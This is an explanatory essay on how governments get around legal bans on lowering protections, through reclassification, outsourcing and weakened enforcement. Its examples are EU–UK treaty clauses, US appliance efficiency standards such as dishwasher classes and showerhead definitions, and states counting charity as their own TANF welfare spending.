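# Evading legal bans on backsliding through reclassification, outsourcing and weakened enforcement

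## What a ban on backsliding covers, and three ways around it

A non-regression clause is a legal provision that forbids a government, or a body it regulates, from lowering a protection below the level already reached. It is also called a standstill clause or an anti-backsliding clause. Most examples come from environmental law, labour law and trade treaties. These clauses respond to the worry that a government will later lower a standard it has raised, either because it is having a bad year or because it wants to draw business away from its neighbours.

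The US Clean Water Act contains a short non-regression clause. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, and permits expire. Legal Planet's *Legal Safeguards Against Deregulation* explains that the regulator generally may not make a new permit weaker than the last, although there are exceptions. A minimum wage, by contrast, is an example of an ordinary minimum. Employers must pay it while it is in force, but the legislature that set it can usually cut it by an ordinary vote. Both rules set a floor, but only the non-regression clause makes it unlawful to lower the floor.

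Protection can shrink under either kind of ban without anyone changing the rule. A government can reclassify people or things so that they fall outside the category the rule covers. It can outsource the work to a private body that the rule does not bind, or binds less. It can also make a proxy change, which alters the enforcement, staffing, budget or measurement on which the rule depends. People have used these routes against rules on showerheads and care homes, and could also use them against a newer kind of rule that requires humans to keep authority over public functions run by AI systems.

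### The five elements of a clause

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which the EU and the United Kingdom signed in December 2020 after Britain left the Union, has a fuller clause against backsliding than the Clean Water Act. The EU wanted the clause because it feared Britain would lower standards to undercut European firms. In the text from the Council of the EU, Article 387 and the articles around it deal with labour and social standards, and they cover five points that any such clause has to settle.

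1. What does it protect? Levels of protection in five areas, among them health and safety at work, fair working conditions and the restructuring of companies. A footnote takes out social security and pensions.
2. Whom does it bind? The EU and the UK, and no employer or contractor. On the EU side only protections common to all member states count, so a member state could apparently cut a more generous rule of its own without breaching the treaty.
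3. Which acts does it forbid? A party may not "weaken or reduce" protection in a manner affecting trade or investment, "including by failing to effectively enforce its law and standards".
4. What is the baseline? The levels in place when the post-Brexit transition period ended, on 31 December 2020.
5. Who judges? Three independent experts, whom either party can call in if consultations have not settled the matter after 90 days. The losing side need not follow their recommendations on how to comply, but if it does nothing the other side may suspend obligations of its own. No worker or trade union can start this procedure.

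Article 391 repeats the pattern for the environment and adds that a target for a later year counts as part of the level in place in 2020. Without that rule, a government could scrap a target for 2030 and argue that nobody was benefiting from it yet.

Reclassification moves something out of the category that the clause protects. As the footnote on pensions suggests, a government could turn a right to sick pay that employers owe their staff into a social security benefit. The treaty would arguably have covered the right before the change, but it would not cover the benefit afterwards. Similar moves are central to disputes over US appliance standards, the protected status of civil servants and judges, US federal agencies that classify their own AI systems, and automated-decision laws that cease to apply once a person joins the process. Some reclassifications are legitimate, because categories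 need boundaries and some things do belong outside them.

Outsourcing exploits the limits on whom the clause binds. A duty on public authorities may not extend to a company, even when the company does the same work for the same people with the same public money. When British councils contracted care out to care homes, it was unclear whether human rights duties applied to the homes. A related dispute concerns Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, where contractors use predictive software to help make coverage decisions.

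Proxy change exploits both the list of forbidden acts and the baseline. A clause that forbids a government from repealing a standard does not forbid it from leaving inspectors' posts empty, which is roughly the complaint the United States made about Guatemala's labour laws. Where a rule compares this year's figure with an old one, a government can pass by counting differently, as US states did when they counted private charity towards the welfare spending that federal law required.

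Freeman and Jacobs (2021), in *Structural Deregulation*, describe how presidents can disable a federal agency without changing its legal mandate. They leave it short of staff and without permanent leaders, sideline its experts, move its money elsewhere, load it with busywork and damage its reputation. Nixon and Reagan used some of these methods, and the first Trump administration used them most aggressively. Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, brought the same charge against the second Trump administration within a month of its start. They find that these methods are less visible than repealing a rule and harder to challenge. An agency that repeals a rule normally has to follow a public procedure, and a court can then review the result. But the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US statute on how agencies make rules, exempts agency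 management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements.

The EU–UK treaty makes failure to enforce labour laws a breach, and Article 388 obliges each side to maintain an effective system of labour inspections. But each party keeps "reasonable discretion" to move enforcement resources to other labour laws that it ranks higher, so long as it decides in good faith and meets its other obligations under the chapter. A government short of inspectors will naturally claim to be using this discretion.

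A weak judge makes all three routes easier. The extreme case is self-classification, in which the body that a rule binds also decides whether the rule applies to it.

### Hacker on hidden retrenchment

One explanation for why people evade a ban instead of fighting for its repeal comes from political science. It draws on welfare programmes where politics was a bigger obstacle to cuts than any legal ban.

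In the 1990s many scholars of the welfare state accepted Paul Pierson's finding that its basic structure had survived attempts by British and American conservatives to shrink it. A cut imposes heavy losses on a group that notices them and spreads small gains over everybody else, and the people who rely on a popular programme organise to defend it. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Jacob Hacker agreed that most of the big American programmes had survived but argued that the protection they gave had not kept up. His simplified model distinguishes four modes of change, based on how easily people who want to change a policy can get what they want within it and how hard it would be to replace.

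| | Policy hard to bend from inside | Policy easy to bend from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Formal change hard | Drift: the text stays, circumstances change, and nobody updates the policy | Conversion: those who run the policy turn it to other ends |
| Formal change easier | Layering: lawmakers add a new policy on top of the old one | Revision: lawmakers reform, replace or repeal the policy openly |

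His example of drift is a clause in a 1974 law on workplace benefits. The clause, which almost no one noticed at the time, exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to stop Congress from amending the clause, which kept hindering state efforts to cover the growing number of uninsured people.

Conversion needs no new law either. In 1978 Congress added section 401(k) to the tax code with little debate. Three years later a private benefits expert pressed the tax authority to rule that the section covered pensions that workers paid into from their own wages, and it agreed. Employers then moved in large numbers from pensions with a guaranteed payout to accounts in which the worker carries most of the investment risk. Hacker classes this shift as mostly conversion, although new tax subsidies helped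 it along. It started with a ruling on what a category contained, which is very like reclassification. Conservatives also built up subsidised private accounts alongside Social Security, the public pension, and this is Hacker's main example of layering.

Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, attributes the American pattern to the number of veto points, the places in a lawmaking process where somebody can stop a bill. Veto points make it extremely hard to abolish a programme. Hacker adds that they also make it hard to repair one.

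A non-regression clause is a deliberate barrier to formal change, so it puts a rule in the top row of the table. If Hacker is right, what happens next depends on the rule. He expects conversion where a policy has unclear aims, leaves administration to others, or serves people who are badly organised. Most reclassification and outsourcing, and much proxy change, would fit there. He expects drift where the rule is tight and well defended. People who draft floors can therefore prevent conversion with precise wording, but circumstances can still change so that the rule protects less, and those who like the result need only block an update.

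The theory has limits as a guide to legal floors. Hacker studied one country over about three decades and did not test what happens when a law forbids cuts. He allows that drift may be entirely unintentional. He also says that American programmes were not radically scaled back, and that better data on their effects in practice were badly needed. His scheme is a good guide to where protection is likely to weaken, but weaker protection does not show that anyone intended it.

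### Measuring a regression

Anyone who suspects a state of evading a ban on backsliding has to show that protection fell, which is hard. In *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, Mitchell and Munro (2023) traced environmental clauses through trade and investment treaties, starting with the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992. More than 150 states have accepted such a clause in at least one investment treaty. Nearly all the clauses require the complainant to show that a state waived or departed from an environmental law in a way that weakened it, and that the weakening served to encourage investment or trade. The clauses don't specify how to identify or measure the weakening.

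Australia shows how hard it can be to identify backsliding. Its renewable energy law set a 2020 target in two forms, 20 per cent of electricity and 41,000 gigawatt-hours. The gigawatt-hour figure was based on a demand forecast that proved too high. Parliament later cut that figure to 33,000 but left the 20 per cent target unchanged, so Australia regressed in gigawatt-hours but not as a share of electricity.

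The Czech Republic had the opposite surprise. In 2005 it designed a guaranteed price for solar power, assuming that solar plants would produce 15 gigawatt-hours in 2010. The price of panels collapsed, and production reached 616 gigawatt-hours in 2010 and 2,182 the year after. Consumers' electricity bills rose sharply, and the government reduced the support. This was a step back from the subsidy that the law had promised, even though the country still had far more solar power than the planners had expected.

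Mitchell and Munro also object that the clauses ignore a state's reasons for reducing protection. Ontario repealed its emissions trading law to save businesses money, while Spain cut its renewable subsidies to avoid defaulting on its debt, and a typical clause treats the two alike. They worry that states will have to pay for reasonable decisions. This remains a prediction, since no tribunal had decided a claim resting directly on one of these environmental clauses when they wrote. The clauses' vagueness also helps governments that want less protection, because they can choose whichever measure of it has not changed. It may even discourage states from adopting stronger protection. New Zealand and Canada warned in UN talks that states might keep their standards low to leave room for later changes.

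Human rights law bans backward steps but sets criteria for permitting some of them, and the UN committee in charge has gone through ten distinct versions of the doctrine, according to *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights*. Supporters of the principle also accept exceptions. *Never Look Back* would let governments relax a rule where they have a clear justification, even though it treats non-regression as already built into domestic and international environmental law. Mitchell and Munro think that overstates how settled the principle is, and they count only a handful of national legal systems that contain it, including those of France, Belgium and Hungary.

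### The test for evasion

If competent lawyers can disagree about whether Australia went backwards, "evasion" needs a narrow meaning. Several things resemble it.

Open repeal changes the text of the law, as Ontario's did. It is lawful under an ordinary minimum and may plainly breach a non-regression clause, but in either case opponents can see it and respond. An honest correction returns a rule to its original purpose after a mistake, and the Czech cut may be an example. A new way of counting can also be an honest correction if the old count was wrong. Agencies also have lawful discretion over what to inspect, since they cannot inspect everything. Freeman and Jacobs exclude ordinary shifts in enforcement priorities from their criticism, which covers only steps that prevent an agency from doing the job the law gave it.

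The test is therefore whether protection fell while the text stayed the same. "Text" means the floor itself, so a government that keeps the statute but rewrites a definition in a regulation beneath it has left the text in place. "Protection" means what the people or things under the rule actually got, before and after, measured by a yardstick that the accuser states in advance. If protection fell, the government has a case to answer, though it may have a good reply, such as correction, discretion or plain drift. Motive is not part of the test, because it is hard to prove and because a ministry's good intentions do not protect a worker whose inspector never comes.

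A human-authority floor is a law that sets a minimum level of human control over certain public decisions, such as refusing a benefit or detaining a person. It can be an ordinary minimum or a non-regression clause, which takes today's level of control as its baseline. Both forms have to answer the same five questions as a treaty on labour standards, so disputes unrelated to AI are relevant to them. An agency could try to evade the floor by describing its software as an aid to staff, buying the decisions from a vendor, or keeping a human reviewer who has no time to disagree. Officials and companies have tried tactics similar to all three against older rules, and courts, regulators and a treaty panel have had to respond. The comparison with older rules is weakest on drift, because AI systems change within months, while a showerhead will do much the same thing in ten years. A floor that describes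 human control in terms of today's systems could therefore go out of date long before anyone tries to evade it.

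## US appliance standards: new product classes and a redefined showerhead

Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, the US Department of Energy sets efficiency standards for household appliances. A non-regression clause (42 U.S.C. § 6295(o)(1)), quoted by Legal Planet, bars the Secretary of Energy from issuing an "amended standard" that raises the energy a "covered product" may use or lowers the efficiency it must reach. For showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals, the ban also covers increases in allowed water use.

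The clause binds the Secretary but not Congress, which can lower any standard by passing a law. Each stricter standard becomes the new floor. Anyone harmed by a standard can sue in a federal appeals court within 60 days, so judicial enforcement is much stronger than under the EU–UK treaty. The clause's weak points are the terms "amended standard" and "covered product". The department can avoid the clause by persuading a court that it has not amended a standard, or that the appliance belongs to a category that has no standard yet.

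### The air conditioner case

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the leading decision on the clause, came from the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. It explains why Congress stopped trusting the department. The 1975 act relied mainly on labels. Amendments in 1978 required binding standards, but the department missed its deadlines and then decided in 1983 that nine products needed no standards. Another appeals court threw out that decision for the eight products in dispute. Environmentalists and manufacturers then negotiated a compromise, and in 1987 Congress passed a law based on it that put the first standards in the statute itself. The law let the department revise them later, but only to make them stricter.

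Congress set a minimum efficiency rating of 10 for the most common central air conditioners. The rating measures cooling delivered per unit of electricity over a season. The Clinton administration raised the minimum to 13, and the new standard appeared in the Federal Register on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush took office. Manufacturers had until 2006 to comply. The department's new leaders postponed the rule's formal effective date, then suspended it indefinitely, both times without asking for public comment. In May 2002 they withdrew the rule and set the minimum at 12. An air conditioner rated 12 uses about 8 per cent more electricity than one rated 13 for the same cooling.

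The department also added a definition to its regulations to defend the change. A standard would become the "minimum required" level only on an effective date the department chose or when it finished reconsidering the standard, whichever came later. Under that definition, the rating of 13 had never become the required minimum.

The judges ruled that a standard becomes the floor when the department publishes it. Otherwise the department could suspend one standard after another and "comply with the EPCA's form, but not its substance", controlling the provision that Congress wrote to limit it. The judges also refused to defer to the department's reading, since Congress was unlikely to have let an agency define the scope of its own power. This is a look-through rule because it depends on a suspension's effect rather than its label. But the case concerned a single product whose standard fell from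 13 to 12, and in 2020 the department found ways to loosen the rules without changing any number.

### A new class for fast dishwashers

Section 6295(q) of the same statute requires the department to set a separate standard for a group of products that use a different kind of energy. The department must also do so for a group with a "performance-related feature" that similar products lack, if the feature justifies a higher or lower standard. Refrigerators that dispense ice through the door are the classic example. The dispenser inherently uses more energy, but people find it useful, so in 1989 the department gave those refrigerators a looser standard, and it has kept the distinction ever since. Section 6295(o)(4) forbids any new standard that would probably eliminate an existing feature from the market.

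In March 2018 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, petitioned for a class of dishwashers that finish in under an hour, arguing that no machine could be that fast and still meet the standards. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2024), a later notice on the dispute, describes the department's response. The department agreed that speed was a performance-related feature. In October 2020 it created a class for dishwashers whose normal cycle takes 60 minutes or less and declared that the existing standards no longer applied to them. It promised to determine the right standard in a later proceeding. In December 2020 it did the same for top-loading washing machines and some dryers with cycles under 30 minutes, and for front-loading washers with cycles under 45 minutes.

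The Department of Energy never issued the standards it had promised for the new class, so those dishwashers were not subject to any cap like the 355 kilowatt-hours a year that Congress had set for standard-size models. *DOE Ensures Dishwashers, Washers, and Dryers Don’t Guzzle Energy*, published by the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, points out that these models could have used unlimited energy and water.

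The department's test procedure defines the normal cycle as the one that the manufacturer's instructions recommend for everyday use on a full load. A company could therefore easily have moved a dishwasher out of the regulated group and into the class by adding a one-hour programme that used a lot of water and recommending it in the manual for everyday use.

The department's own evidence also weakened the case for the petition. The department had already found several dishwashers with cycles under an hour that met the existing standards, but it replied that a separate class might still spur manufacturers to offer more of them.

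No major manufacturer built a machine to use the exemption, and several publicly opposed it, so households probably lost nothing in practice even though the legal protection was gone. But the exemption lasted little more than a year, which is a short time to design an appliance and bring it to market, so it might have caused harm if it had lasted longer.

### What counts as one showerhead

In 1992 Congress limited showerheads to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. It defined a showerhead almost circularly, as any showerhead, including a handheld one, except a safety shower. That left the Department of Energy to decide how to count a fixture with several spray heads. Before December 2020 it treated all the heads sold together for one supply fitting as a single showerhead, so they shared the 2.5 gallons. The rule it issued that month counted each head separately, which raised the legal maximum for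 a fitting with *n* heads from 2.5 to 2.5 × *n* gallons a minute.

| Spray heads on one fitting | Limit if the fitting counts as one (gallons a minute) | Limit if each head counts (gallons a minute) | Most water in a ten-minute shower, before and after (gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 and 25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25 and 75 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 20 | 25 and 200 |

These are legal maximums, and the pipes in many houses could not deliver 20 gallons a minute. But a company could now lawfully sell a three-headed fixture with three times the flow previously allowed, although the text of the limit had not changed.

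There is a decent argument for the 2020 reading. In ordinary English, a fixture with three heads arguably has three showerheads. The law has also never forbidden a homeowner from installing three separate fittings side by side, each with its own 2.5 gallons per minute, so applying the limit to the whole fitting blocks only the cheaper way of getting the same shower.

The opposing argument is that the clause bars raising the maximum water use "of a covered product", and a product sold in one box could use 2.5 gallons per minute before the change and 7.5 after it. This argument is persuasive only if everything in the box counts as one product, which the two sides dispute. Section 6295(q) gives a court criteria for reviewing a new product class, but no similar provision governs a new definition.

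In December 2021 the Biden administration went back to applying the flow limit to the whole fitting instead of to each head. On 9 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to repeal that definition and to skip the usual public comment. The department published the repeal six days later without replacing the definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026), the repeal has taken effect and deregulated the category. The statute still sets a limit of 2.5 gallons per minute, but the regulations no longer state whether it applies to each head or to the whole fitting.

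### The repeal and the Fifth Circuit

In January 2022 the department also revoked the short-cycle classes. It said that the 2020 rules had changed the standards for these machines without applying the statute's criteria for a new standard, and that it now believed the rules had breached the anti-backsliding clause.

Twelve states sued, though Arizona later dropped out. The states had to show that the repeal injured them, and they did so as buyers who had lost the chance to get faster machines. The Montana Highway Patrol, for instance, wanted quick dishwashers and washing machines for its bunkhouses. In *Louisiana v. United States Department of Energy*, Judge Andrew Oldham (2024) wrote for a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that the repeal was arbitrary for two reasons. The panel sent the matter back to the department.

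One reason was that the department had dismissed evidence that its standards backfire. The record suggested that the average dishwasher cycle had grown from about an hour when the programme began to two and a half hours in 2020. Frustrated owners may wash by hand, which by the department's own 2011 estimate takes 350 per cent more water and 140 per cent more energy than a machine. The estimate does not measure how many people switch to hand-washing because their dishwasher is slow, and without that number nobody can tell whether the standards save energy overall. The panel complained that the department had hardly tried to answer this question.

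The other reason was that the department had simply called the 2020 rules illegal. Supreme Court precedent requires an agency to consider alternatives to outright repeal even when its earlier action was unlawful. Oldham suggested that the department could write the missing standards or make the short-cycle machines meet the old ones.

The panel therefore never decided whether the 2020 classes had breached the clause, but it cast doubt on how far the clause reaches. The clause mentions water use only for showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals. Congress set water limits for dishwashers and washing machines elsewhere in the statute, but Oldham thought it unclear that the department had any power to change them. On that reading, the clause would protect a dishwasher's energy efficiency but not its water use, though the opinion left this question open too.

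A side argument in the case exposed a gap in how dishwashers are tested. The department had reassured critics that most dishwashers already offer quick or heavy-duty cycles, which its standards do not cover because it tests only the normal cycle. Oldham treated this as an invitation to evade the statute. He had a point, since a standard that covers only one cycle protects less than it appears to if people mostly use others. The gap existed under both administrations, however.

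### Telling a real class from a pretext

The Fifth Circuit's order forced the department to consider whether speed justifies a weaker standard, a question it had skipped in 2020. The department's answer in December 2024 is the closest thing in this dispute to a proper test of a category.

The department still accepted that a fast cycle is a real feature that some people want. It looked for dishwashers that could clean a full load of normally dirty dishes in under an hour, excluding quick cycles meant for light loads. To qualify, a machine had to score at least 70 on the department's cleaning index with heavy, medium and light soiling. One model in its sample passed, and it used less energy and water than the standards allowed. It contained no proprietary technology, and its design was no different from other similarly efficient machines. The department concluded that a fast cycle, unlike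 an ice dispenser, does not inherently require more energy, and confirmed that the classes would stay withdrawn. The manufacturers' trade association supported the decision, but CEI objected that the department should have set a standard for the class instead.

One model is enough to refute the claim that a dishwasher cannot be both fast and efficient, but it does not show that such machines are cheap to make or would suit every kitchen. The department attributed their scarcity to weak demand and noted that an average household runs its dishwasher only about once every two days. CEI's supporters can reply that demand is hard to measure for a product that hardly exists.

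A court can test a new product class without guessing at the agency's motives, if the agency has gathered the right evidence. It can ask whether the feature needs more energy in a working machine, whether the agency set a limit for the new class when it lifted the old one, and how easily an ordinary product could qualify. The ice-dispenser class does well on all three tests. The 2020 dishwasher class fails the first two on the department's own record, and the definition of a normal cycle suggests that it would fail the third. These failures don't prove bad faith, since officials may sincerely have thought that dishwashers had become too slow.

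Suppose a feature does need more energy, and the products that have it already fall under a strict standard. Section 6295(q) appears to allow a lower standard for them, while section 6295(o)(1) appears to forbid it. No court has yet had to decide which provision controls. If section 6295(q) controls, the department can weaken standards one feature at a time. If section 6295(o)(1) controls, a class carved out of an existing one can never have a looser standard than its members had before. The Second Circuit's reasoning favours the second reading, because the court would not let the department control a limit on itself, a worry that also arises where US agencies classify their own AI systems. But the second reading would lock in a standard that had wrongly ignored a useful feature.

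The Fifth Circuit's compromise, a separate class that meets the old standards, avoids the conflict but may not be available. The department replied that section 6295(q) offers no basis for a class with the same standard as other products, because a class exists to have a different standard.

### The position in late 2026

The second Trump administration has relied less on new classes and more on narrow readings of the clause. In May 2025 the department announced 24 actions on efficiency standards: 21 proposals, one request for information, and two final rules, including the showerhead repeal. The Congressional Research Service highlights two of the department's arguments that the proposals would not breach the clause.

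One argument is that the clause preserves only the levels that Congress wrote into the statute, so the department may undo whatever it later added. A 1987 Senate report gives this some support, since it says future standards may not fall below those in the legislation. But the argument is very hard to reconcile with the air conditioner case, in which the Second Circuit struck down the department's replacement rating of 12 even though it was well above Congress's 10. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) also concludes that the rollbacks are illegal, starting from the wording of the clause. However, courts outside the Second Circuit need not follow its ruling.

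The department now also argues that the clause protects only products the statute itself names as covered, not those the department has added to the list on its own authority. The second final rule of May 2025 withdrew an earlier decision to cover a group of miscellaneous gas products. This is the plainest form of reclassification, because it removes the products from the list altogether.

The department has taken up the Fifth Circuit's doubts about its power to tighten water limits for dishwashers and washing machines. It has moved to return those limits to the values set by Congress, and CEI, which had sued over the issue, welcomed the move. If the department never had the power to tighten the limits, this is a genuine correction and not backsliding.

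The government's broader defence is consumer choice. When the Department of Energy announced a further proposal in July 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright complained of dryers that need several cycles to dry clothes, according to its *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026). The complaint has a basis in the statute, which tells the department to weigh any loss of performance. That is a good reason to refuse a stricter standard but a weaker reason to relax an existing one, because the anti-backsliding clause has no exception for standards that people dislike.

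The July proposal would leave existing standards in place but make them harder to raise. Foley's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the department would have to follow detailed procedures only when it tightens a standard or extends one to more products. A stricter standard would also have to cut energy use by at least 10 per cent over 30 years or save 2 quadrillion British thermal units, roughly 2 per cent of what the United States uses in a year. The department argues that stricter rules need more safeguards because they impose more costs. In *DOE's Proposed Process Rule Revisions*, three former officials, Donohoo-Vallett, Hogan and Shah, reply that weaker rules also have costs, because they penalise manufacturers who have already invested in efficient designs.

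The proposal would encourage what Hacker calls drift, because minimum standards would stay the same while technology improved. The effect could be modest. The Congressional Research Service applied an older, different threshold of 0.3 quadrillion British thermal units to the 26 standards that the department issued between 2013 and 2017. That threshold would have blocked 14 of them, but those 14 accounted for only 8 per cent of the energy saved.

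The anti-backsliding clause does not bind Congress, so Congress can cancel standards without redefining products. In 2025 it passed three resolutions that cancelled recent standards for certain gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators.

Courts can also remove a standard, since the clause limits only what the Secretary prescribes. In June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling that had upheld Biden-era standards for furnaces and water heaters. Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules* reports that the justices told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of the administration's plan to revise the standards. In August the Fifth Circuit ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 standards for ovens and cooktops, according to *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances* (Farah, 2026). An administration that could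 not lawfully weaken a standard itself may therefore benefit from losing a lawsuit that challenges the standard.

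## US welfare spending: counting charity as state effort

The main US cash welfare programme requires each state to report spending a minimum amount of money, whereas appliance standards limit energy or water use, which a laboratory can check. States have met the spending requirement partly by counting the value of groceries from food banks and hours worked by volunteers. A federal regulation allows this.

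Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) replaced an older welfare programme in 1996. Under the old system the federal government reimbursed a share of whatever a state spent, so a state that cut its own spending also lost federal money. TANF instead gives states fixed block grants totalling about $16.5 billion a year. To prevent states from keeping the whole grant while spending none of their own money, Congress added a maintenance-of-effort rule. Each year a state must spend at least 80 per cent of what it spent on the old programmes in fiscal year 1994, or 75 per cent if it meets a target for getting welfare recipients into work or training.

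This is a diluted non-regression clause. Its baseline is a level the states had already reached, but it let them drop a fifth or a quarter below that level immediately. It is also a condition on a grant, not a prohibition, though breaking it is expensive. If a state falls $30 million short, it loses $30 million of its next federal grant and must replace the lost grant with its own money, which does not count towards the floor. *Strengthening Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) as a Safety Net* (2023), a proposed rule from the Administration for Children and Families, the branch of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that runs TANF, puts the cost of falling short at twice the cost of complying. But the penalty depends on the total spending a state reports, and states do not have to report whose money it was.

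### What states may count

TANF has four broad goals: helping poor families care for children at home, moving parents into work, reducing pregnancies outside marriage, and encouraging two-parent families. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026) lists child care, job training, tax credits and pre-kindergarten classes among the many things that states can count. A state that needs a higher total can therefore start reporting programmes it already runs. Officials in Illinois and Massachusetts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, that they had done this (*Temporary Assistance for Needy Families*, 2024). The money is spent on permitted purposes, but reporting an existing programme for the first time does not increase what the state spends.

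Congress foresaw part of this problem. If the old welfare programmes did not cover an activity, a state may count only what it spends on that activity above the 1995 level. But the 1995 level is not adjusted for inflation. If prices have doubled since then, a pre-kindergarten programme that cost $10 million in 1995 now costs $20 million for the same number of children, and the state can report the extra $10 million as effort.

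The 1996 act counts "total expenditures by the State", which does not obviously include spending by a private charity such as a food bank. In December 2004, HHS issued guidance that let states count cash donations and the value of goods and services from private groups. It relied on general rules for federal grants, which let recipients meet cost-sharing duties this way. HHS put the policy into a regulation in 2006 and received no comments on it. The charity must have an agreement with the state and serve families that meet the state's test of need, for a purpose TANF allows. This was a proxy change, because HHS widened what counted as state spending without changing the required percentages or the 1994 baseline.

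By 2012 both parties in Congress were complaining. At a hearing that May, recorded in the House Ways and Means Committee's *State TANF Spending and Its Impact on Work Requirements* (2013), the Republican chairman, Geoff Davis, said that reported state spending had risen by almost a third since 2005. He attributed the growth to reporting, not real increases. Some states multiplied volunteers' hours by an estimated wage and reported the result as spending, and one had apparently counted the hours of Girl Scout troop leaders. "This is not illegal, but that doesn't make it right," Davis said. Lloyd Doggett, the senior Democrat on the panel, feared that poor children would get less help overall if states cut their own funding and counted existing charity in its place.

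### How effort can fall while the total stays the same

Suppose a state owes $100 million a year under the rule, and charities there already spend $30 million on families who qualify. The state can start counting the charities' spending toward the $100 million and either cut its own spending or keep it the same.

| $ million a year | Before counting charity | Counts charity and cuts its own spending | Counts charity without cutting |
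|---|---|---|---|
| State's own spending | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Charities' spending | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total the state reports | 100 | 100 | 130 |
| Help that families receive | 130 | 100 | 130 |

If the state cuts, it still reports $100 million and pays no penalty, but families lose $30 million of help. If it does not cut, families lose nothing and the state has a $30 million surplus on paper.

The example assumes that the charities would have spent the money anyway. If the state's agreement with them had brought in $30 million of new donations, families would have had $100 million both before and after the change. The state would still be making less effort, but nobody would be worse off. HHS thinks the assumption is usually right, because most of the charities were already providing the services when states began to count them.

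A legal minimum measured by a reported total can be evaded this way, whether the total is in dollars or in minutes of human review, because the people who must meet it also look for more things to count.

### The GAO surveys

For GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2012), auditors emailed a questionnaire to the TANF directors of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, which they treated as a state. All 51 replied. The auditors repeated the survey in late 2015 for GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2016), and all 51 replied again. They also interviewed officials in three states.

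| Fiscal year | States counting private spending |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 |
| 2008 | 5 |
| 2009 | 16 |
| 2010 | 24 |
| 2011 | 13 |
| 2012 | 17 |
| 2013 | 16 |
| 2014 | 17 |
| 2015 | 16 |

Over the nine years, 29 states used the option at least once, but few relied on it heavily. Private spending made up more than 10 per cent of the reported total in 11 states and more than 30 per cent in only three: Georgia, Alabama and Missouri. The directors supplied these figures, and GAO did not check them against accounts. Alaska and Michigan gave no amounts.

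Food aid was the most common item, counted by 12 of the 16 states that used the option in 2015. The states interviewed seem to have valued it fairly carefully. Ohio, for instance, used a food bank's records to estimate what share of the food bank's clients would qualify for TANF, and counted only that share of the food. Careful valuation keeps a state from exaggerating what a charity did, but the state can still cut its own budget by the amount it counts.

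The latest GAO report, released in January 2025, covers eight states chosen for variety, so it gives no national count. Two of the eight counted private spending toward their requirements in fiscal year 2023. This spending made up 8.8 per cent of Ohio's requirement, all from food banks, and 15 per cent of New Mexico's. New Mexico's form for charities covers volunteer hours as well as spending.

Georgia is the most extreme case. Private groups, including an Atlanta food bank and the YMCA, supplied 46.4 per cent of its reported total in 2011 and 59.8 per cent in 2015. The Administration for Children and Families reports that in one unnamed state, which must be Georgia, $99 million of private spending went towards an obligation of $173 million. That is 57 per cent, slightly below GAO's 59.8 per cent, and leaves about $74 million for the state to provide.

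Utah led the list in 2011 with 49.4 per cent, but its share had fallen to 14 per cent by the last year it reported to the second survey. Utah may have begun to spend more of its own money, or it may have found other existing programmes to report. Its floor is small, about $25 million in 2024, so even half of it is far less money than Georgia counted.

The surveys did not measure whether services shrank. The best evidence that states made the cut in the example comes from an official in one unnamed state, who told GAO that, as a budget strategy, the state had reduced its own spending on TANF-related services and met the floor by counting private spending on programmes that already existed in the community. Richie accuses Georgia of the same in *Georgia's Abuse of TANF Provision Gets Congressional Attention*, saying it eliminated services such as subsidised jobs while it counted private ones.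 She wrote for the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute, which campaigns against such cuts, and her short article gives no figure for the lost services.

### Why states wanted a higher total

States had other motives besides saving money. Of the 25 states that gave reasons in the second survey, 12 said that meeting the basic requirement was a somewhat or very important reason for counting private spending, and 15 said the same about earning a credit that makes TANF's work target easier to meet.

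The work target requires half of the TANF families that include an adult able to work to take part in work or training. A state gets a lower target if its welfare rolls have shrunk since a base year. Under a 1999 regulation, a state that spends more than the floor may also subtract from its current rolls the number of families that the extra spending could have supported. Suppose a state had 10,000 families on its rolls in the base year and has 10,000 now. Its target is 50 per cent. If it reports enough extra spending to support 1,000 families, it can count its rolls as 9,000, a fall of 10 per cent, and its target drops to 40 per cent.

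The paper surplus in the example can therefore reduce the number of parents whom the state must get into work, even though the food bank's groceries have nothing to do with employment. States took more interest in the credit after Congress toughened the work rules in early 2006. According to the House Ways and Means Committee, 32 states claimed credits for surplus spending in 2009, and 17 of those states would have missed the work target without the credits.

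The recession gave states another reason to count private spending. TANF has a contingency fund for states in economic trouble, but a state can draw on it only if its reported spending exceeds its 1994 level. In 2009 Congress also created a temporary $5 billion emergency fund, which reimbursed 80 per cent of increases in certain kinds of aid. Ten states told GAO that they had counted private spending to get emergency money in 2009, and 17 said the same for 2010. This practice explains much of the 2010 peak.

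These federal funds complicate the charge of evasion. One state said that it would not have qualified for extra federal money in 2009 without counting private spending. That money paid for benefits and services, so poor families there probably got more help, even though part of the effort the state reported was not its own.

### The states' defence

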